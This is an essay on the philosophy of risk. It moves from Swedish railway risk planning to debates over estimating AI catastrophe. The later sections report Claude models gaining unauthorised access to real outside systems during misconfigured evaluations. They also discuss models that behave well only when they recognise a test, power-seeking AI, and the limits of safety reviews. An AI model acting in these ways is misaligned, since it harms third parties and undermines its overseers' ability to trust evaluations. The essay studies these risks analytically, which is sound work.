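The last row counts a sensational find as a threat because the railway's planners made the list. Swedish law protects ancient remains and rare wildlife, so such a find could hold up the work. The planners were uneasy about some bogs along the route that nobody had studied well. For a botanist, a new plant in the bog would be good news, and the railway would be the threat. The discovery might make the schedule less safe but the plant safer, because the law could then protect it.

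The planners also saw landowners, who had a legal right to compensation for lost land, as potential threats to the new line. A farmer with a field on the route would presumably have said that the line threatened the field. But Boholm mostly observed planners, so the study is much better evidence of what they valued than of what farmers valued.

The group also had to decide what belonged on the list. Someone asked whether heavy rain counted, since nobody could prevent it. An official told them to concentrate on what the project could influence, and the talk about floods soon turned to contracts and who would pay if the site flooded. The list had 125 risks in April and 86 in May. Some of the drop may have come from merging risks, which the agency's quality coordinator had said could make some of them clearer. At a meeting in April, the project leader remarked that risk estimates are "very subjective",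 and the group spent most of that meeting on how to fill in the form.

The same event could appear on the list for several reasons. The agency's environmental expert thought that a landslide would be a disaster for the Slumpån. But a bank had already slipped into a stream nearby, and the expert added that if this happened again during construction, people might blame the railway for a slide it had not caused. So a landslide that did no harm to the works could still damage the agency. *Risk entanglement and the social relationality of risk* (von Scheve and Lange, 2023) extends the relational theory to cases where two or more parties face the same threat but have different things to lose.

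### The threat, the valued thing and the connection

The theory behind the study comes from Boholm and Corvellec's *A relational theory of risk* (2011) and has three parts. A *risk object* is something people identify as potentially dangerous, such as a waterlogged riverbank or a landowner's legal claim. An *object at risk* is something they value and think they could lose, such as a river or a deadline. The *relationship of risk* is the connection they draw between the two. Being next to the river does not make the bank a risk to it unless people think the bank could damage the river and have some idea how. They may rely on laboratory tests, a statistical model or a story about an earlier project. The connection always includes a "what if", such as the possibility that the bank will slip if it rains for a month.

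The same thing can be both a threat and something valued, as groundwater was when builders drove a railway tunnel through Hallandsås, a ridge in south-west Sweden. According to Sweden Underground's *Hallandsås Tunnel*, studies showed that blasting through the rock would let great quantities of water into the tunnel, so the engineers treated the water as a threat. But the tunnel also lowered groundwater levels, and residents of the ridge saw the water as something the tunnel threatened. Sjölander-Lindqvist's *Conflicting Perspectives on Water in a Swedish Railway Tunnel Project* (2005) examines how the residents and the developer each understood the water.

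Boholm and Corvellec conclude from the meetings near Trollhättan that people identify risks by first settling what matters to them and then looking for what could harm it. They therefore advise risk managers to ask what they value and why, and what their priorities lead them to overlook. For example, a public agency that puts costs first may miss threats to the service it provides.

The contents of the planners' sticky notes are evidence that values come first. It is hard to see why anyone would list the discovery of a new bird as a danger unless they already had a deadline in mind. The notes do not quite prove this, since the planners wrote down each threat before what would suffer from it.

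### Two things that "relational" can mean

A river that floods an uninhabited valley every spring is a hazard, but there is not much of a risk if nobody cares about anything in the valley. If people build a village there, there is a risk, even though the river behaves as before. This supports what we can call the *exposure claim*: there is a risk only if something that somebody values could come to harm. The box of chocolates is another example, since it posed no risk to a guest without the allergy.

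The *recognition claim* is much stronger than the exposure claim. It holds that there is a risk only if somebody has connected the threat with the valued thing. The two claims are easy to confuse. In *Organisational risk as it derives from what managers value*, Corvellec (2010) writes that there is no risk unless something of value "is considered to be at stake". The words "considered to be" make this the recognition claim, since the exposure claim requires only that something of value is at stake. *A relational theory of risk* likewise describes risk as emerging from people's thinking in a particular situation.

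The Hallandsås tunnel shows why the difference matters. In 1997 the builders used a sealant called Rhoca Gil, and Skanska, the contractor, says that tests then found high levels of acrylamide, a poison, in the wastewater. Fish died, and cattle that drank from the streams suffered paralysis. The farmers valued their cattle, and the water could harm them as soon as enough of the poison reached it. The exposure claim implies that the cattle were at risk from then on. The recognition claim implies that they were not at risk until somebody connected the poison with the streams, by which time some might already have been paralysed.

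Walter's smoking in 1900 also fits the exposure claim but not the recognition claim. Boholm herself seems to have rejected the recognition claim when she argued with Ferreira that builders who handled asbestos had been at risk all along.

Boholm and Corvellec could reply that their theory, as they describe it, explains why and how people *consider* something a risk. For that purpose the recognition claim is nearly a truism, since nobody can consider a riverbank a risk to the fish without connecting the two. The claim is wrong only as an account of when there is a risk.

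*Risk, Danger, and Trust*, a later refinement of the theory, distinguishes dangerous relationships from risky ones. One could also try to save the theory with this distinction, by saying that the cattle were in danger from the start but became at risk only when people noticed. This is consistent, but "danger" now means what "risk" meant in our original question. The farmers would still want to know how great the danger was, and whether that depended on physical chances or on somebody's evidence.

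The exposure claim does not say who has to do the valuing, or how. In 2009 the International Organization for Standardization defined risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". Aven, who discussed the divers, asks whether there would then be no risk if nobody had defined any objectives. Surely there could be, since people value their lives even if they never state survival as an objective. The undiscovered plant in the bog is a harder case, because nobody knows it is there and so nobody values it in particular. We can say that people value rare plants in general, or that the plant matters whatever anyone thinks. On either answer, the railway threatens the plant even before a botanist finds it.

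### Rosa against Aven and Renn

The sociologist Eugene Rosa defended something close to the exposure claim. In *Metatheoretical foundations for post-normal risk* (Rosa, 1998), he started from realism, the view that the world is as it is regardless of what we think, and tried to incorporate the best ideas of those who see risk as a social construction. He defined risk as a situation or event in which something humans value, including humans themselves, is at stake and the outcome is uncertain.

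Aven and Renn (2009), in *On risk defined as an event where the outcome is uncertain*, thought this a sound foundation for research but objected that it does not fit the way people talk. If a risk is a state of the world, they argued, we cannot call it high or low or compare it with another. They suggested defining risk as "uncertainty about and severity of the consequences" of an activity, with respect to something that humans value. Aven explains elsewhere that if the definition left out severity, traffic would be a small risk even in a country where it kills thousands every year, because the number of deaths varies little from year to year and so is not very uncertain.

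In *The logical status of risk*, Rosa (2010) replied that Aven and Renn had conflated what risk is with how we know about it, and that this makes their definition contradict itself. He repeated that risk is a state of the world, independent of anyone who perceives it.

Rosa has a good answer to the point about high and low risks. An earthquake is an event, yet it can be large or small, so a state of the world can in principle be more or less risky. But the word "uncertain" in his definition is as ambiguous as "may or may not occur". If it means that nobody knows whether the bank of the Slumpån will hold, risk depends on what people know. If it means that the outcome is not yet determined, Rosa can keep his realism, but his definition no longer covers cases like Ruth's wall, and perhaps not the riverbank either.

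Aven has tried to make uncertainty objective in another way. He argues that nobody would seriously dispute that future events are unknown, and that this does not depend on what any one person knows. So the uncertainty is objective in the sense that everyone agrees about it. That is fair, but the uncertainty is still a fact about what people know, and it would change if somebody found a way to predict landslides. It also applies equally to every riverbank in Sweden, so planners need to know more to say that one bank is riskier than another.

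Henrik Merkelsen, a Danish researcher on risk communication, criticised both sides in an article that became part of his thesis *The Expert-lay Controversy in Risk Research and Management* (2011). He argues that Rosa's case depends on treating "risk" and "danger" as synonyms, and that they are not. He thinks the concept of risk contains "probabilistic agency", roughly the idea of somebody acting in the face of uncertain odds, whereas a boulder above a path can be dangerous without anyone acting. He adds that one dictionary defines a stake as something "placed at hazard", so Rosa's definition comes close to saying there is a risk when something we value is at risk.

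He objects that Aven and Renn separate the concept of risk from its use in practice, which he thinks a definition meant to match ordinary speech cannot do. He concludes that risks are real only "within a subjective ontology", which seems to mean that they exist only from the point of view of people who face or make decisions.

Merkelsen is probably right about taking a risk, in Rescher's sense. But people also speak of running a risk, as Walter did, and a definition that has to match the way we speak should cover that use.

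Despite their dispute, Rosa joined Aven and Renn in 2011 to write a paper on whether risk exists independently of the people who assess it. The paper sorts definitions of risk by how they answer that question. Aven still separates the concept of risk from its measurement. In a podcast from the University of Stavanger (2025), he says that risk as Rosa defines it is not a social construction at all, but that any measurement of it always is, because an analyst has to make judgements. He also rejects the German sociologist Ulrich Beck's claim that risks and perceptions of risk are the same thing. He says that perceptions may include feelings that have no place in a professional assessment, although the public sometimes notices uncertainties that experts have left out.

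### Is risk a fiction?

Some writers deny that risk is real. Mitchell Dean's *Risk, calculable and incalculable* (1999) begins with a remark by François Ewald, a French historian of insurance: "Nothing is a risk in itself; there is no risk in reality." Ewald added that anything *can* be a risk, depending on how one analyses the danger.

His reason comes from how insurers work. A house fire is a misfortune for one family. An insurer counts the houses in a city, finds that about the same number burn down each year, and works out what each owner should pay. The fire then belongs to a class of events with a rate and a price, which is roughly what Ewald means by a risk. Dean agrees that risk is a set of ways of ordering reality so that people can calculate with it. In a later interview with *Politique Internationale*, Ewald called risk "a fiction, a way of thinking about reality".

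The psychologist Paul Slovic wrote in 1999 that "danger is real, but risk is socially constructed." He argued that people invented the concept of risk to help them cope with dangers, and that every assessment of risk mixes science with judgement. Psychology, culture and politics all affect that judgement. Analysts also have to choose what to measure, as with the accidents in coal mines.

Jasanoff (1999), in *The Songlines of Risk*, notes that the French tolerate nuclear power better than the Germans do, and that Americans fear cancer more than the British do. She compares formal risk assessment to the songlines of Aboriginal Australia, the paths along which, in Bruce Chatwin's account, the land did not exist until the ancestors sang it. Formal assessment can likewise leave out risks that its methods don't cover. Assessors of cancer risks, for instance, have traditionally studied one substance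 at a time, and so tended to overlook people exposed to several, such as asbestos workers who smoke.

These are good reasons to doubt that assessing a risk is simply measuring a quantity in the world. Whether they show that risk is unreal depends on what "socially constructed" means. In 2012 the philosopher Niklas Möller distinguished three senses of the term, which he illustrated with money, women and quarks.

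Money would not exist without social practices. Banknotes would be only paper if everyone stopped treating them as money. Women existed before anyone had the concept of a woman, but classifying people as women changes how others treat them and how they see themselves. With quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons, only the concept is social. Physicists needed centuries of shared work to form that concept, but quarks already existed.

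All three senses apply to something on the railway. A yellow entry in the agency's list is like money, since it would not exist without the agency and its form. The landslide is a little like the second example. The bank can't react to being called a risk, but planners who call it one may reinforce it, which makes it less likely to slip. One planner thought the probability score was too high because, although landslides happened every month, there were protective measures. The concept of risk is like the concept of a quark. The word "risk" appeared in Europe only around the end of the Middle Ages, and the mathematics of probability came later still, but riverbanks had been falling on people long before then.

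Only the first sense makes the existence of risk depend on our practices, and even in that sense risk is not a fiction. Möller points out that there are objective truths about money. If a phone is worth $200 less than it was last year, its owner cannot change that by believing otherwise.

Ewald is therefore right that insured risks would not exist without insurers, but it does not follow that there is "no risk in reality" in the sense that matters to the owner of a wooden house. He also weakens his case in the interview by saying that practically everything can be "put" at risk except events for which we lack the data to calculate probabilities. On that view, the deep-sea divers of the 1970s faced no risk because nobody had followed enough retired divers to know what became of them. Most people would say the lack of data made the divers' situation worse.

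Möller replies to Slovic by comparing risk to oil. A country's oil is real even though politics, money, wishful thinking and poor geological models may distort estimates of its reserves, and one driver can still have less oil in the tank than another. Likewise, if analysts' estimates of a risk are biased, that gives us no reason to think the risk itself is unreal. Möller also asks why Slovic counts danger as real, since culture affects what people call dangerous just as it affects what they call risky.

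This answers the argument from bias, but it does not show that risk is like oil. There is a definite amount of oil underground, and drilling can reveal it. It is much less clear that a landslide into the Slumpån had a definite probability which the planners' 3 got right or wrong. Spiegelhalter doubts that most probabilities outside physics and games of chance are estimates of anything. So a version of Slovic's view survives Möller's reply. The bank, the river and the ways one could damage the other are real, but there may be no single correct number for the size of the risk.

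### Facts and values in one landslide

Hansson argues in a 2010 article that risk has both objective and subjective components and involves both facts and values. He rejects the view that physical facts alone determine a risk, as well as the view that societies construct risks independently of physical facts. He thinks each is a failed attempt to make a complex concept simple. He says the real task is to identify the objective and subjective components in a statement about risk and work out how they combine.

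In the landslide example, the steepness of the bank, the amount of water in the soil and the weight of a new bridge are objective facts. So is what a sudden load of mud would do to the fish. The planners could have been wrong about any of these, even if they had all agreed.

The probability score of 3 was also about a factual matter, whether the bank would slip during building. But the score had a large subjective component. When the group tried to estimate the probability, nobody had an answer, and somebody suggested a 3. Another group might have settled on a 2. Still, the planners could not reasonably have chosen any number they liked. If engineers had drilled into the bank and found solid rock, then even if everyone felt comfortable with a 3, it would have been too high on that evidence.

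The consequence score of 5 combined a prediction with a value judgement. The environmental expert predicted serious damage to the river. Giving that damage the highest score meant judging it to be as bad as anything else on the list, including a long delay or a bill for many millions. No study of fish could establish that comparison, but Möller warns against concluding that the value judgement is therefore subjective. Some philosophers believe that there are objective truths about what is good and bad, and if they are right, the planners could have been mistaken about how much the river mattered. It is also a mistake to assume that everything factual in a risk estimate is objective, since the 3 was a guess about a fact.

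There are also facts about values. The agency's form counted harm to the environment as a kind of consequence, and anyone could check this without caring about the environment.

The planners chose to multiply the two scores, which gave the landslide a 15. This makes a discovery with a probability score of 1 and a consequence score of 5 count the same as a near-certain nuisance with a probability score of 5 and a consequence score of 1. That makes sense only if each step on one scale is worth as much as the same step on the other. If a probability score of 1 had meant 1 in 1,000 and a score of 5 had meant 1 in 2, the score would have risen fivefold while the probability rose 500-fold, and the products would have badly understated the difference between rare and common events.

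Möller doubts that the facts about a risk can be separated from values, because values already affect how we measure it. He is clearly right about the planners' 15, which they could not have calculated without deciding how bad a damaged river would be. By contrast, doctors can calculate body mass index, a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres, and argue afterwards about which scores are unhealthy.

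The probability of a landslide looks like a better candidate for a feature of the world, because we can ask how likely the bank is to slip without asking how bad that would be. Somebody still has to decide which events to count, though. Möller's example is a comparison of the safety of driving and flying when some fatal car crashes are suicides. Including the suicides makes driving look more dangerous, although they have little bearing on how safe the road is for an ordinary driver. The planners had a similar problem with the slide that might have happened anyway. If the bank gave way during building for purely natural reasons, the damage to the river would be the same, and the public might blame the railway. Drilling into the bank would not settle whether to count that slide among the railway's risks, because that depends on what the list is for.

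## AI catastrophe: what could make the risk real

The railway planners had to guess how probable a landslide was, but Swedish riverbanks had slipped many times before. People also publish probabilities that AI will wipe out humanity, an event with no precedent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of 99.9% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, and less than 0.01% from Yann LeCun. Hinton and LeCun both helped to develop the neural networks behind today's AI.

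People known for their estimates of AI risk may not be typical. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers and asked some of them how likely advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that 1,321 researchers answered, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

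Kauk put the same question to 241 language models in November 2026. The median answer was 10%, and the answers varied far less than the researchers' did. This agreement is weak evidence because the models were trained on overlapping collections of human writing. About 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer from an audience at Harvard fell between 40% and 60%. The audience had chosen to attend, and the organisers had added a note about "unimpeded" AI to the question.

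The most careful estimates come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records at predicting world events) spent months estimating risks and trying to persuade one another. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the experts' median estimate of the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

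| Who answered | The event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| **Superforecasters, 2022** | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| **AI experts, 2022** | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| **AI researchers, 2023** | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| **Language models, 2026** | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no date | 10% |
| **Harvard audience** | Extinction or severe disempowerment, with "unimpeded" AI | 40–60% |

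Some of the tournament's shorter-term predictions can now be checked. The organisers asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The superforecasters' median answer was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, but AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone who trusted either group to trust the superforecasters, and this result weakens that advice. But it doesn't show that 0.38% is too low an estimate of extinction risk. The forecasters underestimated how soon AI would reach this level of capability, and extinction would also require a failure to control very capable AI.

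### What the forecasters disagree about

Some of the spread in estimates comes from differences in the questions. Extinction by 2100 is a narrower event than extinction or disempowerment at any date, so one person can consistently give 1% to the first and 5% to the second. People may also be thinking of different AI systems. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that he thought most current language models were "pretty well aligned", meaning roughly that they behave as their makers intend, but that he was still very worried about later ones. In September 2026, CBS News reported his estimate of the chance of human extinction in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. That estimate is consistent with today's chatbots being harmless.

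But the tournament's participants all answered the same question, and hardly any changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them for persuading others. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in outlook that had little to do with AI.

The experts and superforecasters had shared most of their evidence but weighed it differently, unlike two people betting on a coin that only one of them has seen land. The early estimates for the asteroid 2008 TC3 also differed because of their starting assumptions, until a few more observations brought them into agreement. Nobody has found an equally decisive observation for AI, and people with different outlooks would probably interpret most of the likely observations differently.

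### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these numbers should guide public policy. If two forecasters announced an 80% probability that aliens would land within ten years, we would ask for their evidence and would not defer to the figure without it. Narayanan and Kapoor look for three kinds of support for these numbers and find none.

Insurers support their figures by counting accidents among similar drivers. For AI extinction, people have suggested counting extinct animal species, accidents that killed many people, or upheavals such as the industrial revolution. We can't learn much from any of these about whether people would lose control of a machine more intelligent than they are. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that extrapolating from the few deaths AI has caused would probably give a tiny probability,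 but one that applies only to present technology.

Astronomers can estimate the risk of asteroid impacts larger than any that people have seen, because they have counted thousands of small impacts and have a good theory that relates size to frequency. Narayanan and Kapoor accept those estimates, but say there is no comparable theory of technological progress or of how governments will respond to it.

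That leaves the forecaster's judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". We might still trust forecasters with good records, as we trust a doctor who can't explain a correct hunch, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a record of predicting elections is evidence of skill at predicting extinction. They also argue that ordinary scoring would not reveal that a forecaster exaggerates small risks. One forecaster might always give the true probability, while another does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one question in a hundred, and then only slightly. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million predictions to show reliably that the first forecaster is better, and under another it would take about a trillion.

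They also argue on political grounds that a government that restricts what people may do has to justify itself to those people, and that "a forecaster felt it was 10%" is not a justification a reasonable person must accept.

### Probabilities without frequencies

Narayanan and Kapoor don't object in principle to giving a unique event a probability, a practice the blogger Scott Alexander has defended. Every election and war is unique in some respects, but we can still check whether a forecaster is calibrated, as with the heart-attack calculators, even if the events in the test don't resemble one another.

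The argument about exaggerated small risks also depends on mixing rare events with common ones. Suppose we ask the second forecaster only about events whose true probability is one in a million, and she gives each a 1% chance. If she were right, about ten of them would have happened after 1,000 questions, but almost certainly none will have, so this test would quickly reveal the exaggeration. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that such a test would have to use earthquakes and lottery wins, and that skill at forecasting those may not carry over to AI. That seems right, but the problem is then the lack of similar cases again rather than a failure of scoring.

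Another defence of numbers is that people have to make decisions even when nobody can supply a good estimate. A legislator who votes against a safety law because nobody can justify an estimate of 10% has still made a choice about the danger, just as Joan's doctor makes a choice by not prescribing a statin. Numbers at least let other people check that choice for consistency. For example, nobody can coherently give 5% to extinction caused by AI and 2% to extinction from all causes.

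Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people misunderstand the numbers anyway. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because her probability of AI doom was only 15%. But this example supports the case for stating numbers at least as well, because nobody would have noticed how alarming her view was if she had only said "I'm an optimist".

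The objection does show that 5% or 10% shouldn't be treated as a measurement, but it doesn't show that the right number is close to zero. An estimate of 0.0001% would need supporting evidence too. In the 1970s nobody could have justified a figure for what deep diving would do to divers' health, but the lack of a figure didn't make the dives any safer.

Narayanan and Kapoor mostly respect this distinction. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader of their essay asked how they could know that if the risk can't be estimated. They could answer that comparing two risks is sometimes easier than measuring either. For example, we can know that seat belts save lives without knowing how likely we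 are to crash. But they would still need a reason to think that restrictions increase the risk, and the unreliability of forecasts doesn't give them one.

This view doesn't make every imaginable disaster a risk, because we can point to causes already at work in the case of AI but not in the case of the aliens. Companies are trying to build machines that outdo people at nearly everything, and according to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), there are no settled methods for measuring whether such machines might try to escape human control. These are reasons for concern even though they don't give us a probability of catastrophe.

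### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith finished in 2021, divides one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. The route involves AI systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what power would do for them. To reach his overall estimate, Carlsmith gave each step a probability, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

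| Step | Probability | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| **People become able to build such systems at a feasible cost** | 0.65 | Technology and investment |
| **They have strong incentives to build and use them** | 0.80 | Economics and politics |
| **Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed but attractive ones** | 0.40 | Mostly how training works |
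| **Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage** | 0.65 | How the systems behave, and where people use them |
| **This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power** | 0.40 | A contest between AI and human responses |
| **The loss of power is an existential catastrophe** | 0.95 | Largely a judgement of value |

Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

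or about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His original numbers also show how learning about one step can change the total. Someone in 2026 who thinks that recent progress has settled the first two steps, and who keeps the other four numbers, gets 9.9%.

Dividing the question up helps people find where they disagree, but it doesn't make the answer much more secure. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points brings the result to 12%, and lowering each by ten points brings it to 1.8%. Few people could confidently choose 0.40 over 0.50 for how hard it will be to build safe systems.

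Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* is mainly about this uncertainty. It multiplies uncertain conditional probabilities to get a best estimate of the risk of about 1.6%. Bates warns that averages mislead when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, and prefers to say that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

A smaller example illustrates his point. Suppose a disaster requires three steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. That gives eight equally likely combinations. The average probability of disaster is 12.5%, but it is 8.1% or less in seven of the combinations and 72.9% in the eighth.

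Someone who had to bet without knowing which combination was actual should still use 12.5%, by the rule Lewis applied to a coin whose chance was uncertain. Anyone who speaks of "a world where the risk is below 3%" also assumes that our world has its own, unknown level of risk. That assumption makes sense for a coin, but whether it makes sense for AI depends on whether Carlsmith's steps have chances at all, and it seems that some do and others don't.

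### What a trained model would do

How an existing AI model would behave in a new situation is the part of the risk most like asbestos in a wall, because the numbers that determine the model's behaviour are fixed once training ends. When a language model receives some text, it calculates a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, and a program then uses random numbers to pick one. The model, input and settings together therefore determine the probability that the output will be, say, a command that disables a security system. That probability doesn't depend on what anyone believes, and there is about as much reason to call it an objective chance as there is for the probability of heads on a tossed coin.

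This risk is hard to measure. Suppose that, in one situation, a model does something dangerous in one run out of a million. Testers who run that situation 10,000 times have about a 1% chance of seeing it. If customers then put the model in the same situation ten million times, it will happen about ten times. This assumes that the testers thought of the right situation, and they could easily miss it because there are far more possible inputs than anyone could try.

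Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cybersecurity evaluations in which the instructions told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A mistake in the set-up had connected the models to the real internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but missed the fourth because that search had left out some transcripts from tests with internet access. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

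People disagree about what the incidents reveal. According to a list of criticisms discussed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz 2026), the company told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later backed away from that claim. The models may have attacked real systems only because their instructions described a simulation, or they might have done so anyway. Just as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it, there is a fact about which of these is true of a given model even if nobody tests it.

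Carlsmith's fourth step depends only partly on facts like these, because it also covers models that nobody has trained yet. Those models have no properties to discover so far, though facts about present training methods may make some kinds of model more likely than others.

### Choices that people have yet to make

The probability that governments will require safety tests, or that a company will release a model its own staff distrust, is a much weaker candidate for an objective chance. If the world is deterministic, every such choice may already have a chance of 0 or 1. If it isn't, Lewis's best summary of the world's history is still much less likely to include a probability for a single board decision than a half-life for caesium.

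A widely believed forecast of an AI catastrophe might also lead governments to act, which would make the forecast too high, whereas NASA's announcement of a 3.1% chance of impact had no effect on the asteroid 2024 YR4. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay thought this undermined the whole approach. With an asteroid, we can ask how likely it is to hit if nobody does anything. AI has no such baseline, because it wouldn't exist without human activity, and companies work on making their products controllable as part of ordinary business.

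This is a good objection to a single all-purpose figure, but less so to probabilities that state their conditions, which Hájek takes to be the basic kind. Suppose a government estimates the probability of catastrophe at 6% if it leaves companies alone and 4% if it makes them submit to outside tests. It needs both figures to decide. An outsider could calculate a 5% probability by treating the government's decision as a coin toss, but that figure wouldn't help the government choose. The note about "unimpeded" AI in the Harvard question was a rough attempt to state such a condition, though readers could still have imagined very different futures.

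Carlsmith's final 0.95 is his probability that a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe. That depends on what would follow the loss and how much human control matters in itself. If machines took over every important decision and people lived long and comfortable lives, some would think everything worth having had been lost, and others would not mind much. More data about AI would not settle that disagreement. The survey question requires the same judgement, because the word "similarly" leaves researchers to decide which kinds of disempowerment are as severe as extinction.

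### A low risk and a good case for one

A review published in October 2026 shows that a risk can be low without anyone having good evidence that it is. Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. METR, which evaluates AI models and the risks they pose, examined that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but they thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because training had made them safe or safeguards would stop them. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

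There is no contradiction here. Suppose we start with a 5% probability that a model has a severe hidden fault, and the model passes a series of tests. Suppose also that a sound model would pass with probability 95% and a faulty one with probability 5%. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a fault falls from 5% to

(0.05 × 0.05) / (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.3%

Suppose that a faulty model behaves well whenever its input looks like a test, and so has an 80% chance of passing. The same clean result then lowers the probability that the model is faulty only from 5% to 4.2%. In March, METR (2026) raised the concern that good results are weaker evidence if models can recognise tests, in a review of Anthropic's report on its Claude Opus 4.6 model. Cotra makes a similar point about published alignment scores, which may show only that training has taught a model to do well on those tests.

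A person could therefore believe that a model may well have a hidden fault and also that the risk is low, because even a faulty model could not do enough damage. That was roughly METR's position. But companies are working hard to remove the limits on what models can do. METR's "low" is therefore not very resilient, in the sense used for the asteroid, and we already know that greater capability would undermine it.

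METR has made the same distinction elsewhere. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI that automates research was very low. In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July 2026 models were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

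We should not give too much weight to METR's agreement in October. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review fairly lightweight. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review, though it made no redactions. Their criticisms are easier to check, because they concern what the company's argument can support.

### When the argument may be wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) why this matters so much when someone claims that a risk is tiny. They were writing partly about fears that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. Physicists had argued that the probability was minute. But the argument itself might contain a mistake, and the full probability has to allow for that:

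P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a company argues that its new model has a 1 in 100,000 probability of causing a catastrophe. We think there is a 90% probability that the argument is sound. If it is flawed, we would put the risk at 1%. Then

P(harm) = 0.00001 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.001

or about 1 in 1,000. This is a hundred times the company's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

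Careful work can also contain such flaws. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of about six megatons of TNT. It released fifteen because a form of lithium they had treated as inert took part in the reaction, an error they would not have found by rechecking their arithmetic.

In its report, Anthropic claims that its "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning roughly that it has considered the important ways things could go wrong. This is a claim about whether the argument is sound, which is what the Castle Bravo scientists got wrong. Anthropic also calls it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The four claims supporting this judgment use only the weaker terms "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they would fail for different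 causes, but a model that behaved well whenever it seemed to be under test might undermine more than one of them.

The formula applies to alarming arguments too. Suppose an argument implies a 50% probability of extinction. If we think the argument has a 20% probability of being sound, and would put the risk at 1% if it is flawed, our overall estimate is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8, or 10.8%. Finding a flaw in such an argument should move our estimate back towards what it would have been without the argument, but it does not show that we are safe.

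Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't use a model to work out how likely it is to be wrong, or how great the risk would be if it were, so anyone who makes this allowance is guessing. In the company's example, the total depends on the 1%. If we had put the risk in case of a flaw at one in a million, the total would have stayed close to 1 in 100,000.

So the formula is a poor way to estimate a risk, but a better way to test someone else's estimate. If the risk would be 1% without the company's argument, then to show that it is below 1 in 50,000, the company needs the probability of a flaw to be below about 1 in 1,000. Very few arguments are that reliable, and it is hard to believe that any are in a field without settled methods. A company could still claim that the risk is "low", as METR accepted, but it should not state the risk to five decimal places.

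### What "the AI risk is real" could mean

Two people who argue about whether the AI risk is real may be making different claims, and different discoveries would prove them wrong.

If risk is chance, calling the AI risk real means that existing systems, together with the companies and governments around them, have a real tendency to end in catastrophe. This can be tested for a particular model in a particular situation. Millions of realistic trials without a dangerous act would count against such a tendency, provided that the model could not distinguish the trials from ordinary use. A proven explanation of how the model works, showing that it could not produce such an act, would be stronger evidence. But there may be no such chance for the catastrophe as a whole, because too much depends on human choices. Someone who held that risk is always chance might then have to say that there are facts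 about the size of some parts of the AI risk, but not about the size of the whole.

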